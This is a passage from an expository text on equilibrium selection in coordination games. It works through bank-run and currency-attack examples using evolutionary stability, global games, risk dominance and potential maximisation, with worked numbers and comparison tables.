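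Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that the wait can be short, even in a large population, if people interact mainly with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 depositors sit in a circle and each one's payoff depends only on the two people beside her. If one depositor stays by mistake, a neighbour who reconsiders soon afterwards sees one of her two neighbours staying. Staying then pays 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so she stays too. Each of the two now has a neighbour who stays, so both have reason to keep staying, and the people on either side of them have the same reason to join. With mistakes 1% of the time, staying usually spreads round the whole circle within about a month. An isolated run does not spread this way, because a depositor with one neighbour still staying prefers to stay.

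This reply works well for technologies or customs that people share with a few contacts. It works less well for banks, because a depositor's money is at risk from everyone's withdrawals, not just her neighbours'. Like Ennis and Keister's learning process, the evolutionary argument also relies on practice, which depositors rarely get.

### Which mistakes are rare?

A deeper objection is that mistakes may not be equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that economists usually interpret mistakes as experiments, and people have less reason to experiment when they are doing well. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Action 1 is payoff dominant, but action 2 is risk dominant because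 a player who switches alone loses 6 when both were choosing action 2 and only 4 when both were choosing action 1.

In a large population, about 40% of people must make mistakes to upset the equilibrium where everyone chooses action 1, and about 60% to upset the one where everyone chooses action 2. With equal mistake rates, action 2 prevails. But when everyone chooses action 1, they all get the highest payoff in the game, so they seem to have little reason to experiment. Suppose the mistake rate is ε when action 2 is the best reply, but only εᵃ, with a greater than 1, when action 1 is. In a population of N, the probability of leaving the action 1 equilibrium is then roughly ε to the power 0.4aN, compared with ε to the power 0.6N for the action 2 equilibrium. Action 1 therefore prevails if a is above 1.5. When ε is 1%, this means the mistake rate when action 1 is the best reply must be below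 0.1%.

Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, for any long-run outcome possible without mistakes, some set of small mistake rates makes the population spend almost all its time close to it. In a game with several strict equilibria, where each player's action is her only best reply, suitable rates can therefore select any of them. The rates have to approach zero at different speeds. If mistakes in one equilibrium were always ten times rarer than in the other, for example, the usual prediction would still hold in the limit. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a precise prediction needs a theory of why people make mistakes, which the original models lack, but they don't argue that any particular pattern of mistakes is realistic.

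Feinberg (1994), in *Evolutionary Selection of an Equilibrium*, partly defends the case for risk dominance. If mistake rates are random, and high rates are possible but very unlikely, the population again moves towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that the population can instead reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium if people imitate whoever is doing well rather than work out a best reply. The evolutionary case for risk dominance is therefore strong when people respond sensibly to current behaviour and err at similar rates whatever others are doing, and much weaker otherwise.

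### Attitudes to risk

The models above also assume that people care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βR)).

As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. A negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes, which makes the person risk averse, and a positive β makes her risk seeking.

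Mohammadi and colleagues find that sufficiently risk-seeking populations end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse ones at the maximin equilibrium, in which each player chooses the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. In the bank game that action is running, which guarantees 0, while a depositor who stays could lose 1 − θ. If one equilibrium is both payoff dominant and maximin, a large enough population selects it whatever its attitude to risk. The same pattern holds whether people make all mistakes at the same rate or make mistakes less often when they would lose more, though the value of β at which selection switches can differ.

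Their formula for the first kind of mistake gives a simple result in the bank game. A depositor stays if the share of others staying is at least

(e^(β(1 − θ)) − 1)/(e^β − 1),

and a large population selects staying when this share is below one half. The next table shows how strong the bank must be for that to happen.

| β | Attitude to risk | Staying selected when θ is above |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | More risk averse | 0.72 |
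| −1 | Risk averse | 0.62 |
| 0 | Neutral | 0.50 |
| 1 | Risk seeking | 0.38 |
| 2 | More risk seeking | 0.28 |

With equal mistake rates, applying ordinary risk dominance to payoffs rescaled for people's attitudes to risk gives the same answer. Rescaling doesn't affect payoff dominance, which depends only on which equilibrium each player prefers, but it can change risk dominance, which depends on how much payoffs differ. Game theorists often define payoffs to include attitudes to risk already, and rescaling those payoffs would count the attitudes twice. But a regulator usually knows depositors' gains and losses only in money. If she applied the cutoff of 1/2 to money payoffs at a bank with θ = 0.6, she would expect calm, but a large population of depositors with β = −2 would be in a run most of the time.

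## Global games: how small private errors can leave one equilibrium

Evolutionary models favour risk dominance among people who play the same game many times, which few depositors do. The theory of global games makes a definite prediction even for people who play once. It assumes that each depositor has a private estimate of the bank's strength, with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the idea for games with two players and two actions. It showed that, as the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly ruling out bad choices leads the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

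### How the reasoning spreads

In the two-depositor game, a depositor who runs gets 0, and one who stays gets θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs. Suppose each depositor's signal is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Before seeing their signals, the depositors regard all values of θ in a very wide range as equally likely. A depositor with signal x then expects θ to be x, and thinks the other's signal is as likely to be above x as below it.

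A depositor with a signal below 0 runs, because she expects to lose money by staying even if the other stays. A depositor with a signal of 0.01 would stay if she were sure that the other would, but she assigns a probability of 0.47 to the other's signal being below 0, in which case the other runs. She therefore expects at most 0.01 − 0.47 = −0.46 from staying, so she runs too.

Once depositors with signals just above 0 are sure to run, those with slightly higher signals will run too. Repeating the argument rules out staying at all signals below 0.15, then below 0.25, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40. The same reasoning works from the other end, because a depositor with a signal above 1 stays whatever the other depositor does. This rules out running at signals above 0.85, then above 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60.

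The two lines of reasoning meet at 1/2. A depositor at the upper edge of the signals where everyone runs thinks the other depositor will run with a probability of at least 1/2. If her signal is below 1/2, she therefore runs, and so do depositors with slightly higher signals, so the edge moves up until it reaches 1/2. In the only equilibrium, depositors run on signals below 1/2 and stay on signals above it. The procedures of joining in and dropping out now both lead to this equilibrium, so the largest-run and smallest-run equilibria are the same.

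The cutoff stays at 1/2 however small the errors are, although smaller errors require more rounds of reasoning. With a standard deviation of 0.01, ruling out staying at a signal of 0.4 takes more than 40 rounds. With no errors, both equilibria exist for every θ between 0 and 1.

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) explains that a tiny error can matter this much because it destroys common knowledge. Suppose errors never exceed 0.01 and both depositors see a signal of 0.6. Each knows that θ is above 0, and so that the bank is not in the range where running is dominant. To know that the other knows this too, a depositor needs a signal of at least 0.03, since the other's signal could be 0.02 lower than hers. Each further level of knowledge requires another 0.02, so at a signal of 0.6 the depositors have 30 levels but not 31.

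The argument also works only if signals are finely graded. In the earlier example with three signals, reasoning from the two ends determines what low and high types do, but middle types could still either run or stay. With a continuous range of signals, there is always a depositor just past the edge of the range where behavior is already determined, who thinks the other depositor is on the far side of that edge with probability of about 1/2. Smaller errors also give each depositor more information about the bank, so shrinking them is different from increasing similarity in the earlier sense, which holds that information fixed.

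The same result holds in two-player, two-action games with unequal players. When such a game has two strict equilibria, the one with the larger product of losses survives, whatever the shape of the error distribution. This gives Harsanyi and Selten's product test a justification that doesn't depend on their requirements.

### Many players and the uniform belief

Suppose many speculators each decide whether to attack a currency peg. Attacking costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the peg falls. The peg falls if the share attacking is at least θ, the strength of the economy. Each speculator sees θ with a small private error, and again nobody has prior information about θ.

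Suppose every speculator attacks when their signal is below some cutoff x\*. As the economy's strength, θ, rises, fewer speculators see signals below x\*, so the share attacking falls. At one value of θ, called θ\*, the share attacking equals θ\*. The peg falls when θ is at or below θ\* and survives when θ is above it.

To find θ\*, we start with the marginal speculator, whose signal is exactly x\*. The others attack if their signals are lower than hers, so she needs to guess her rank. Her rank depends on how her error compares with other people's errors, which she can't learn from her signal. A signal of 0.4 could be a high reading of a weaker economy or a low reading of a stronger one. She therefore regards every rank as equally likely. With nine other speculators, she would give a probability of 1/10 to each number of lower signals from 0 to 9. With a very large number of others, she thinks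 the share with lower signals is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Morris and Shin call this uniform belief Laplacian, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

The attack succeeds if the share attacking is at least θ\*, and under the uniform belief this has a probability of 1 − θ\*. The marginal speculator must be indifferent between attacking and not, so

1 − θ\* = c, or θ\* = 1 − c.

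If attacking costs 0.6, the peg falls when θ is at or below 0.4. With normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cutoff signal is about 0.375. A speculator with that signal thinks there is a 60% chance that θ is below 0.4, so her expected gain equals her cost. As the errors shrink, nearly everyone attacks when θ is below 0.4 and almost nobody does when it is above.

Only the marginal speculator holds the uniform belief. A speculator with a much lower signal correctly expects most of the others to attack, but Morris and Shin show that she would make the same choice if she adopted the uniform belief. In the large bank game, a depositor could estimate θ from her signal, treat every share of others staying as equally likely, and stay if θ − 1 + 1/2 is positive. This rule gives the same cutoff of 1/2 as dozens of rounds of reasoning about other people's reasoning. The prediction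 therefore requires less reasoning from players, though the rule doesn't explain why they would choose that belief over any other.

### How the prediction changes policy analysis

With full information and θ between 0 and 1, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria for any cost of attacking, c, between 0 and 1. If everyone attacks, the peg falls and each speculator gains 1 − c. A speculator who attacked alone would lose c. The next table shows the value of θ below which the peg falls.

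| Cost of attacking | Smallest attack, full information | Global game | Largest attack, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The predicted effect of a tax on currency speculation depends on which equilibrium the analyst expects. In the global game, raising the cost of an attack from 0.6 to 0.8 saves every peg with θ between 0.2 and 0.4. If the analyst instead expects either extreme, the tax achieves nothing unless it makes attacking unprofitable altogether.

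Foreign currency reserves work in a similar way. Suppose extra reserves mean that the share attacking must reach θ + 0.1 to break the peg. By the same calculation, θ\* falls from 0.4 to 0.3. At θ = 0.35 the reserves save the peg, although they are far too small to withstand an attack by everyone. Morris and Shin describe this effect as entirely strategic when errors are very small, because each speculator holds back expecting others to do the same.

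Morris and Shin's 1998 paper contained a mistake that shows why the uniform belief matters. They assumed that, as signal errors vanish, the marginal speculator thinks the peg equally likely to fall or survive. In the simple attack game she thinks it falls with probability c, because the gap between her signal and θ\* shrinks in proportion to the errors. Morris and Shin later corrected the formula and credited Frank Heinemann with finding the mistake.

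The correction changes a policy conclusion. Under the original formula, speculators' total wealth had no effect on θ\* when their information was precise, and the 1998 paper concluded that capital controls would then do little. With the uniform belief, greater wealth raises θ\*. If speculators become twice as rich, a share of only θ/2 can break the peg, so θ\* solves 1 − θ\*/2 = 0.6 and rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

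Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, apply the theory to a penalty for early withdrawal. In their model, θ is the logarithm of the return on the bank's investments, and patient depositors run when θ is below 1/2. A 10% penalty lowers this cutoff to about 0.39. With full information, the same penalty would remove the run equilibrium only for θ between about 0.89 and 1, and its effect at most other banks would be unpredictable. A penalty of about 39% would end every run on a bank that could repay patient depositors if they waited, but it would also fall on people who need their money early, so it isn't obviously worthwhile.

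In another, less intuitive example from Morris and Shin, lenders decide whether to renew a loan, and those who refuse receive collateral instead. More collateral reduces the loss from a failure, but it also makes refusing more attractive, so the project fails more often. With their numbers, the loan is worth 0.5 in advance without collateral and only 0.24 with collateral worth 0.1.

In the single equilibrium, both depositors run when θ is between 0 and 1/2, even though both would be better off if both stayed. If they could tell each other their signals before choosing, this game would also have an equilibrium in which they report honestly and stay whenever θ looks positive. That would no longer be an equilibrium if each depositor gained from the other's staying even when she herself ran, as in Aumann's stag hunt.

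The theory also affects how to interpret the evidence that banks with poor fundamentals are the ones that fail. Sunspot models don't explain why panics should strike weak banks. In a global game, depositors become pessimistic about one another exactly when the bank looks weak, so Morris and Shin argue that a correlation between weakness and runs is not evidence against self-fulfilling panics. Their argument is right, but it doesn't apply to the already insolvent banks that Correia and colleagues describe, where running was probably each depositor's best choice whatever the others did.

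### Why public information can restore several equilibria

So far nobody has had any idea of θ before seeing a signal. Suppose instead that all speculators start from the same public forecast m. Let τ be the precision of the forecast and β the precision of each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The attack game has a single equilibrium, whatever the forecast and the cost of attacking, if

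τ < √(2πβ).

Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026) use the condition in this form in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*. When β is 8, it requires τ to be below about 7.09.

The condition comes from the marginal speculator's beliefs. If the peg falls whenever θ is at or below some value b, she thinks the attack succeeds with probability

Φ([τ(b − m) − √β × Φ⁻¹(b)]/√(β + τ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In equilibrium this probability equals c. Raising b has two opposite effects on it. The term with τ grows, because a higher b lies further above the forecast and so looks more likely to exceed θ. The term with √β pulls the other way, because breaking the peg at a higher b takes a larger attack. Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π), the second effect is always stronger when τ is below √(2πβ). The probability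 then falls steadily as b rises, and equals c only once.

Suppose c and the forecast are both 0.5 and β is 8. If τ is 5, there is only one equilibrium, in which the peg falls when θ is at or below 0.5. If τ is 10, there are three equilibria, and the highest θ at which the peg falls is 0.06 in one, 0.50 in another and 0.94 in the third.

A precise forecast has this effect because people can use it to estimate how their signals rank, while the uniform belief requires the speculator at the cutoff to have no such information. If the cutoff is well below the forecast, she suspects that her own signal is unusually low. She expects most of the others to have higher signals and hold back, which makes her reluctant to attack and supports the low cutoff. If the cutoff is well above the forecast, she expects most of the others to have lower signals and attack, which supports the high cutoff.

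Private information has to be much more precise than public information to prevent this. If τ doubles, β must quadruple. If the forecast has a standard error of 0.1, for instance, private signals need a standard error below about 0.025. The linear bank game has a slightly different condition, under which a β of 8 allows a τ of up to about 8.6.

Even with one equilibrium, public news has an outsized effect. In the bank game with β = 8 and τ = 4, suppose a depositor is undecided at a public forecast of 0.5, and the forecast then falls slightly. To keep her undecided, her private signal must rise about 3.3 times as much as it would if she cared only about what the forecast revealed about the bank. The difference arises because she expects other depositors to have seen the same forecast.

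The equilibrium also depends on how fast the two kinds of error shrink. Yildiz shows in his MIT lectures that if private errors shrink only in proportion to the square of the public error, the equilibrium can stay unique while the cutoff depends on the forecast. In one such example, depositors stay only if they expect θ to be above 0.78 when the forecast is 0, but above 0.22 when the forecast is 1. With a forecast of 0, a depositor who is almost certain that θ is 0.6 would run, although staying is risk dominant. To reach the risk-dominant outcome in general, an analyst has to assume that private errors shrink faster than the square of the public error.

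These results complicate the case for transparency. The 1998 paper recommends prominent public announcements to restore common knowledge that the economy is sound, and suggests that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was public than because of its size. An announcement that puts θ above 1 would end an attack, but one that makes an intermediate θ common knowledge allows both equilibria. At θ = 0.6 in the attack game with c = 0.6, speculators with only private signals would leave the peg standing, whereas precise public information would make an attack possible. At θ = 0.2, where the peg would otherwise fall, such information would make its survival possible.

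People may also be unsure how accurate their information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui 2024) considers players who judge each action by its worst case over a range of possible accuracies. In one example, a project pays each investor 2 if conditions are good and more than two thirds of people invest, and −1 otherwise. Conditions are good with probability 1/2, and each person gets a signal that is correct with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. A person with a bad signal stays out because, in the worst case, the signal is accurate. A person with a good signal also stays out because, in the worst case, signals are worthless and half of the others get bad signals and stay out, so too few people invest. Nobody investing is therefore the only equilibrium. If people knew that the signals were worthless, everybody investing would also be an equilibrium.

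Ui finds that such doubts favour whichever action has a certain payoff. They make currency attacks less likely, because holding back is safe, but make lenders more likely to refuse to renew loans. In the two-depositor game, running is the safe action.

### When more runners make running less attractive

The spreading argument assumes that each extra runner makes running more attractive. In Diamond and Dybvig's model this stops being true once the bank runs out of money, so Goldstein and Pauzner had to do without that assumption. In Diamond's numerical example, the advantage of running falls from 1.28 when 78 depositors run to about 1 when all 100 do, because each runner then has only a 78% chance of being paid.

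One step in the proof fails when more runners can weaken the incentive to run. To rule out staying at a given signal, the proof assumes that the others run only at signals where they are sure to run, and shows that running is still better. But that assumption may no longer be the least favorable to running, so the step doesn't cover cases where more of the others run.

Goldstein and Pauzner rely on a weaker property. As the number of runners rises, the advantage of running changes sign only once, from negative to positive, and stays positive even as it later shrinks. They also assume that private errors are uniformly distributed, so all errors within a fixed range are equally likely. Under these assumptions, they prove that exactly one equilibrium in cutoff strategies exists, and then that no other kind of equilibrium exists. Morris and Shin extend the first result to a wider class of error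 distributions, including the bell curve, but leave open whether the second extends too.

Goldstein and Pauzner also had to add a range of very good conditions in which waiting is best even if everyone else runs. Diamond and Dybvig's model has no such range, because if a run exhausts the bank, anyone who waited gets nothing, however high the investment's return would have been. The range can be extremely unlikely, but it has to exist, since the reasoning that works down from the best conditions starts with depositors who are certain to wait.

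The uniform belief still determines the cutoff, as a calculation with Diamond's numbers shows. Suppose depositors care about their average payoff and see the investment's return, R, with very small private errors. The 25 who need money early always withdraw, and the marginal patient depositor thinks that every possible number of other patient depositors running is equally likely. Running pays her about 1.24 on average, and waiting pays about 0.45 × R, so she waits only if R is at least 2.77. In Diamond's example R is 2, so the patient depositors would run, although each would get 1.813 if they all waited.

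If the bank promised only 1.1 for early withdrawal, patient depositors would wait whenever R was at least about 1.60, so a bank with R = 2 would be safe. The promise that makes the bank useful to people who need money early also determines how often it fails. Goldstein and Pauzner can therefore calculate the probability of a panic from the terms of the deposit contract, and find conditions under which banks make people better off overall despite panics, a question that Diamond and Dybvig's model left open.

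### Information from prices and policies

The uniqueness condition treats public information as fixed, but markets also produce public information. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, add a financial market to a coordination game. The asset's price combines traders' private information into a noisy public signal, which becomes more precise as that private information improves. They find that small private errors then guarantee several equilibria, the opposite of the standard result.

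Suppose, for illustration, that the price makes public information half as precise as private information, so that τ = β/2. The uniqueness condition, τ < √(2πβ), then holds only while β is below about 25. Above that, better private information allows several equilibria instead of ruling them out. Angeletos and Werning also find that the price itself can take several values for the same fundamentals, and that smaller errors can increase volatility even when the equilibrium is unique. The problem is especially serious for currency attacks and runs on listed banks, because everyone can see a price.

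A government's actions can also reveal information. Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed in 2006 that this can restore multiple equilibria, because speculators' expectations about policy can be self-fulfilling. If speculators expect a central bank of moderate strength to raise interest rates, the bank may have to raise them to show that it can hold the peg. If they read nothing into interest rates, the bank has no reason to raise them.

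Learning over time has a similar effect. In a model that Yildiz describes, speculators can attack repeatedly and receive new private information each period. If the peg survives the first attack, everyone learns that the economy is not among the weakest. This information is public, so later attacks can occur in some equilibria but not in others, even though first-period play is the same as in the standard model.

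Angeletos and Pavan (2012), in *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria*, reply that the theory remains useful without a single equilibrium. They look for predictions that hold in all equilibria of a model in which policy reveals information. In every equilibrium, weaker governments are more likely to fall, and only governments of intermediate strength intervene. The probability of intervention approaches zero as private information becomes more precise. A government that could commit to a policy before learning its own strength could guarantee a unique equilibrium, but weak governments do better if they keep the option to intervene.

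None of these predictions holds in every equilibrium of the full-information version, where almost any outcome is possible. This is a good defence of the method, but it is a weaker claim than the original, because an analyst can say which governments are at greater risk and can no longer calculate a threshold like 1 − c.

### A defender nobody can see

Lukyanov and Yosifov find several equilibria without any new public information. Their version of the attack game includes a large investor who wants the peg to survive. He has a private signal and decides whether to pay for a defence at the same time as the speculators decide whether to attack, so nobody can learn from his choice before acting.

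The defender acts only when his signal about the economy's strength is in a middle range. His resources can't save the peg if the economy is very weak, and they aren't needed if it is strong. When speculators are reluctant to attack, his help decides the outcome in a wider range of conditions, so defending is more often worth the cost. Speculators who expect him to defend then have reason to be reluctant. When they are more willing to attack, that range narrows and he defends less often, so their willingness to attack is also justified.

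Lukyanov and Yosifov prove with computer-checked arithmetic that one set of parameter values gives exactly three equilibria in symmetric cutoff strategies. In this example, private precision is 8 and the precision of the prior is 0.001, far below the limit of 7.09. Attacking costs 0.919, defending costs 0.71, and the defence cancels out attacks by 80% of speculators.

| Speculators attack on signals below | Defender acts on signals between | Range of θ in which defence is decisive |
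|---|---|---|
| −0.943 | −0.487 and −0.129 | −0.620 to 0.004 |
| −0.560 | −0.236 and −0.157 | −0.437 to 0.044 |
| −0.413 | Never acts | −0.360 to 0.081 |

In the third equilibrium, the peg falls when θ is at or below 0.081, which is the usual 1 − c. The other two exist because the defender's effect on speculators' payoffs rises and then falls as the cutoff changes, so the marginal speculator can be indifferent at more than one cutoff.

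The example shows that precise private signals do not guarantee a unique equilibrium when a hidden player responds in this way. It is harder to say how often this matters, because Lukyanov and Yosifov chose the numbers to produce the result and did not estimate them from a real crisis. The three equilibria persist under small changes in those numbers, but if defending cost more than about 0.93, the defender would never act and the usual unique equilibrium would return. In all three equilibria, the peg survives when θ is above 0.081.

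### Other small changes to beliefs

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that a single equilibrium survives in a broad class of coordination games as private errors vanish. But with more players or more actions, which equilibrium survives may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin mention an example with two players and four actions, and a currency attack in which one large trader joins many small ones and the outcome depends on whether the large trader's information is more precise than theirs. The prediction is safer when all players are alike and have two actions, as in the bank and attack games above.

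Sunspots, which affect behaviour only because people expect them to, do not necessarily bring back multiple equilibria. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, show that the currency-attack model still has a unique equilibrium when speculators can condition their actions on irrelevant events. Private sunspots can also replace small errors about fundamentals as a source of uniqueness. According to Lukyanov and Yosifov, a 2025 paper by Yuliyan Mitkov uses them to derive a unique probability of coordination when there is no uncertainty about fundamentals.

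A theorem that Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz published in 2007 poses a more general challenge. Roughly, if an action survives the repeated elimination of bad choices, and every action would be dominant in some conceivable circumstances, then some tiny change in beliefs makes that action the only one to survive. Adding small private errors is one such change, and other changes select different equilibria.

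In the two-depositor game, a depositor's choice can depend on her beliefs about the other's beliefs, even many levels up. Suppose a depositor is sure that θ is −0.1, so she runs. A second is sure that θ is 0.6 but also sure that she faces the first, so she runs too, because staying would pay 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A third is sure that θ is 0.6 and that she faces the second, so she also runs. The chain can continue until a hundred depositors each believe that θ is 0.6 and that they face the one before. The last is sure that θ is 0.6, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on for a hundred levels, yet running is her only sensible choice. If the chain had started with a depositor who was sure that θ was 1.1, the last depositor would stay, even though only her beliefs at the 101st level would be different.

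Defenders of global games can answer that these beliefs are contrived, whereas people do estimate a bank's strength with private errors. Angeletos and Pavan answer more cautiously that an outside observer has little data on what people believe about each other's beliefs, and none that would reveal the 12th level, let alone the 101st. If different small changes select different equilibria, an observer who is unsure which change best describes people's beliefs is also unsure which equilibrium they will play. A regulator who relies on the cutoff of 1/2 therefore needs reason to think that depositors learn about the bank mainly from separate sources, rather than from a share price or news feed they all watch.

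## Where the selection rules agree and disagree

Risk dominance, global games and evolution with equal mistake rates select the same equilibrium when two identical players have two actions each, and when members of a large population play in pairs. With three players, they can select different equilibria. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares several selection rules in games where each player chooses between a safe action and a joint project.

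### One project, three people

Three people each choose between joining a project and taking a safe payoff x, which lies between 0 and 1. The project pays each person 1 if all three join, and nothing otherwise. The game has only two equilibria without randomising, one where all three join and one where nobody does.

Payoff dominance selects the project for every x below 1. Van Damme and Carlsson question this with a bet between two people who cannot communicate. Each wins $10,000 if both accept, but someone who accepts alone loses $90,000. Someone who declines neither wins nor loses money, so the bet corresponds to x = 0.9. Under payoff dominance, both should accept, but van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate.

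To extend risk dominance to three players, Harsanyi and Selten suppose that each player expects the other two to act alike, and joins if the probability she gives to both joining is at least x. With all values of that probability equally likely, as before, each player joins with probability 1 − x, independently of the rest. Each therefore thinks that both others will join with probability (1 − x)², so the project is risk dominant when

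(1 − x)² > x.

The two sides are equal at x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

In the global game, each person estimates the safe payoff with a small private error and joins if the estimate is below a cutoff. Under the uniform belief, someone whose estimate equals the cutoff thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will join, so the cutoff is 1/3.

To apply stochastic stability, suppose the same three people reconsider one at a time and occasionally make mistakes, as the ten depositors did in the earlier example. When everyone is in the project, one person's mistake can end it by giving the other two a reason to leave. Starting the project when everyone is playing safe takes two mistakes, because a person who sees only one other in the project still prefers x. Safety is therefore stochastically stable for every positive x. If people make mistakes 1% of the time, the group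 spends 99 times as long with everyone safe as with everyone in the project, even at x = 0.01.

Van Damme and Carlsson also discuss two rules by Werner Güth and his co-authors. The first extends Harsanyi and Selten's product of losses to all three players by comparing (1 − x)³ with x³, so the cutoff is 1/2. Under the second, each player assumes that the other two each join independently with probability 1/2, so the cutoff is 1/4.

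| Rule | Project selected when x is below | x = 0.2 | x = 0.35 | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 1 | Project | Project | Project |
| Product of losses | 0.5 | Project | Project | Tie |
| Risk dominance | 0.382 | Project | Project | Safe |
| Global game | 0.333 | Project | Safe | Safe |
| Independent fifty-fifty beliefs | 0.25 | Project | Safe | Safe |
| Stochastic stability (fixed group, equal mistake rates) | 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

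### Whether the others act together

Three of these rules (the product of losses, the global game and independent fifty-fifty beliefs) imply that each of the other two players joins with probability 1/2. They differ only in how often those two players act alike. Under the product of losses, the two always act together, so both join with probability 1/2. Both join with probability 1/3 under the global game's uniform belief, and with probability 1/4 if they act independently.

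With two players, each faces only one other player, so the question of whether the others act together or independently doesn't arise, and all three rules give a cutoff of 1/2. Risk dominance gives 1/2 as well, because 1 − x equals x at x = 1/2. With three players, risk dominance first assumes that each player expects the other two to act as a block, but the belief on which she bases her final choice treats them as independent.

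In the global game, the connection between the other players' choices follows from the information players have. A player at the cutoff compares both of the others' estimates with her own. If her estimate is too high, both of theirs are probably lower, and if it is too low, both are probably higher. Van Damme and Carlsson regard this as the main advantage of the approach, since the other rules rely on more or less ad hoc accounts of how players reason.

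But the result depends on people being uncertain about the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but may be tempted away by a hare. If the hunters are all estimating how many hares live in the forest, their errors lead to a single equilibrium. In a second model, each hunter has a separate 1% chance of meeting a hare worth more than the stag, and the safe payoff is otherwise 0.35. A hunter who expects the other two to hunt the stag unless they meet such a hare puts the probability that both will hunt it at 0.99², or about 0.98, so she joins them. The stag hunt therefore remains an equilibrium, but so does everyone going off alone, and small independent temptations don't select between the two. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the choice of model has to depend on the setting.

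The ranking of the rules reverses if the project succeeds when only two people join. A person then needs at least one of the others to join, which is less likely if the others act as a block. The cutoff is 0.5 under the product of losses, 0.618 under risk dominance, 0.667 in the global game and 0.75 with independent fifty-fifty beliefs. In the fixed group, one mistake can start the project but cannot end it, so stochastic stability selects the project for every x below 1.

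The rules disagree more in larger groups. With ten people and a project that needs all of them, the cutoff is 0.5 under the product of losses, 0.176 under risk dominance, 0.1 in the global game and about 0.002 with independent fifty-fifty beliefs. The cutoff under the product of losses does not depend on group size, which van Damme and Carlsson find counterintuitive and Güth himself recognised as a possible defect.

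In the large bank game, by contrast, payoffs are linear in the share of others who stay, so it doesn't matter whether the others act together. Every rule in the table except payoff dominance gives a cutoff of θ = 1/2. An analyst therefore needs to choose carefully among these rules when payoffs have a sharp threshold, as in a currency attack.

### How much the counting of mistakes depends on the model

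The prediction that the safe equilibrium is always selected is the least secure figure in the table. In *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, Maruta and Okada (2007) use the same kind of mistake counting to explain their results, but warn that it is only rough because it ignores how much a player loses by leaving each equilibrium.

In their model, people respond to a sample of past rounds rather than to the latest one. Suppose each person in the three-person group looks at 20 rounds and x = 0.2. Someone in the project leaves only if at least one of the others was missing in 16 of those rounds, which takes 16 mistakes. Someone playing safe joins if both others joined in the same 4 rounds, so getting all three to join takes 12 mistakes, 4 by each person. The project now takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave, so it is stochastically stable.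 In general, the cutoff is x = 1/4.

The cutoff is the same in a large population whose members meet at random in threes. If a share p of people join, both partners join with probability p², so joining is the best reply when p is at least √x. Starting the project takes mistakes by a share √x of the population, and ending it takes mistakes by a share 1 − √x, so the project is selected when √x is below 1/2. Maruta and Okada say their general results differ from those of a 1996 paper by Kim, which uses random matching, because of such differences in how people adjust.

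Maruta and Okada's main finding is that payoffs far from either equilibrium can decide which one is selected. In one of their examples, four people choose between A and B. Suppose each person earns 6 if all four choose A and 10 if all four choose B. If A also pays a tiny amount when two or three people choose it, while B pays nothing unless all four do, then everyone choosing A is the only stochastically stable equilibrium. Giving the tiny payments to B instead reverses the result. An analyst who estimated only what people earn when everyone coordinates would miss the payoffs that determine which equilibrium is selected.

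### Potential maximisation

Some games have a potential function, which assigns a number to each combination of actions. When only one player switches actions, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley suggested in 1996 that the combination with the highest potential is a natural one to select.

In the three-person game, set the potential to 0 when nobody joins. The first two people to join each give up x and get nothing, so the potential falls to −x and then to −2x. The third gives up x and gains 1, which brings the potential to 1 − 3x. This is above 0 when x is below 1/3, the same cutoff as in the global game. The cutoffs match because the total change in potential is three times a person's average gain from joining when none, one or both of the others have joined, and the uniform belief gives these three cases equal weight.

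Potential maximisation can select the equilibrium with lower total welfare. At x = 0.35, it selects safety, although the three people together get 3 from the project and only 1.05 from playing safe. This happens because the change in potential when someone switches includes only that person's own gain. When the third person joins the project, it excludes the gain of 1 to each of the other two.

One argument for the rule is that its prediction holds under many kinds of uncertainty. Takashi Ui proved that if the game has its stated payoffs with probability close to 1, there is an equilibrium in which people almost always play the potential-maximising actions, whatever form the remaining uncertainty takes. This is compatible with Weinstein and Yildiz's result that a tiny change in beliefs can select any surviving action, because people with the beliefs they describe can be very rare, and Ui's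 result allows for rare exceptions.

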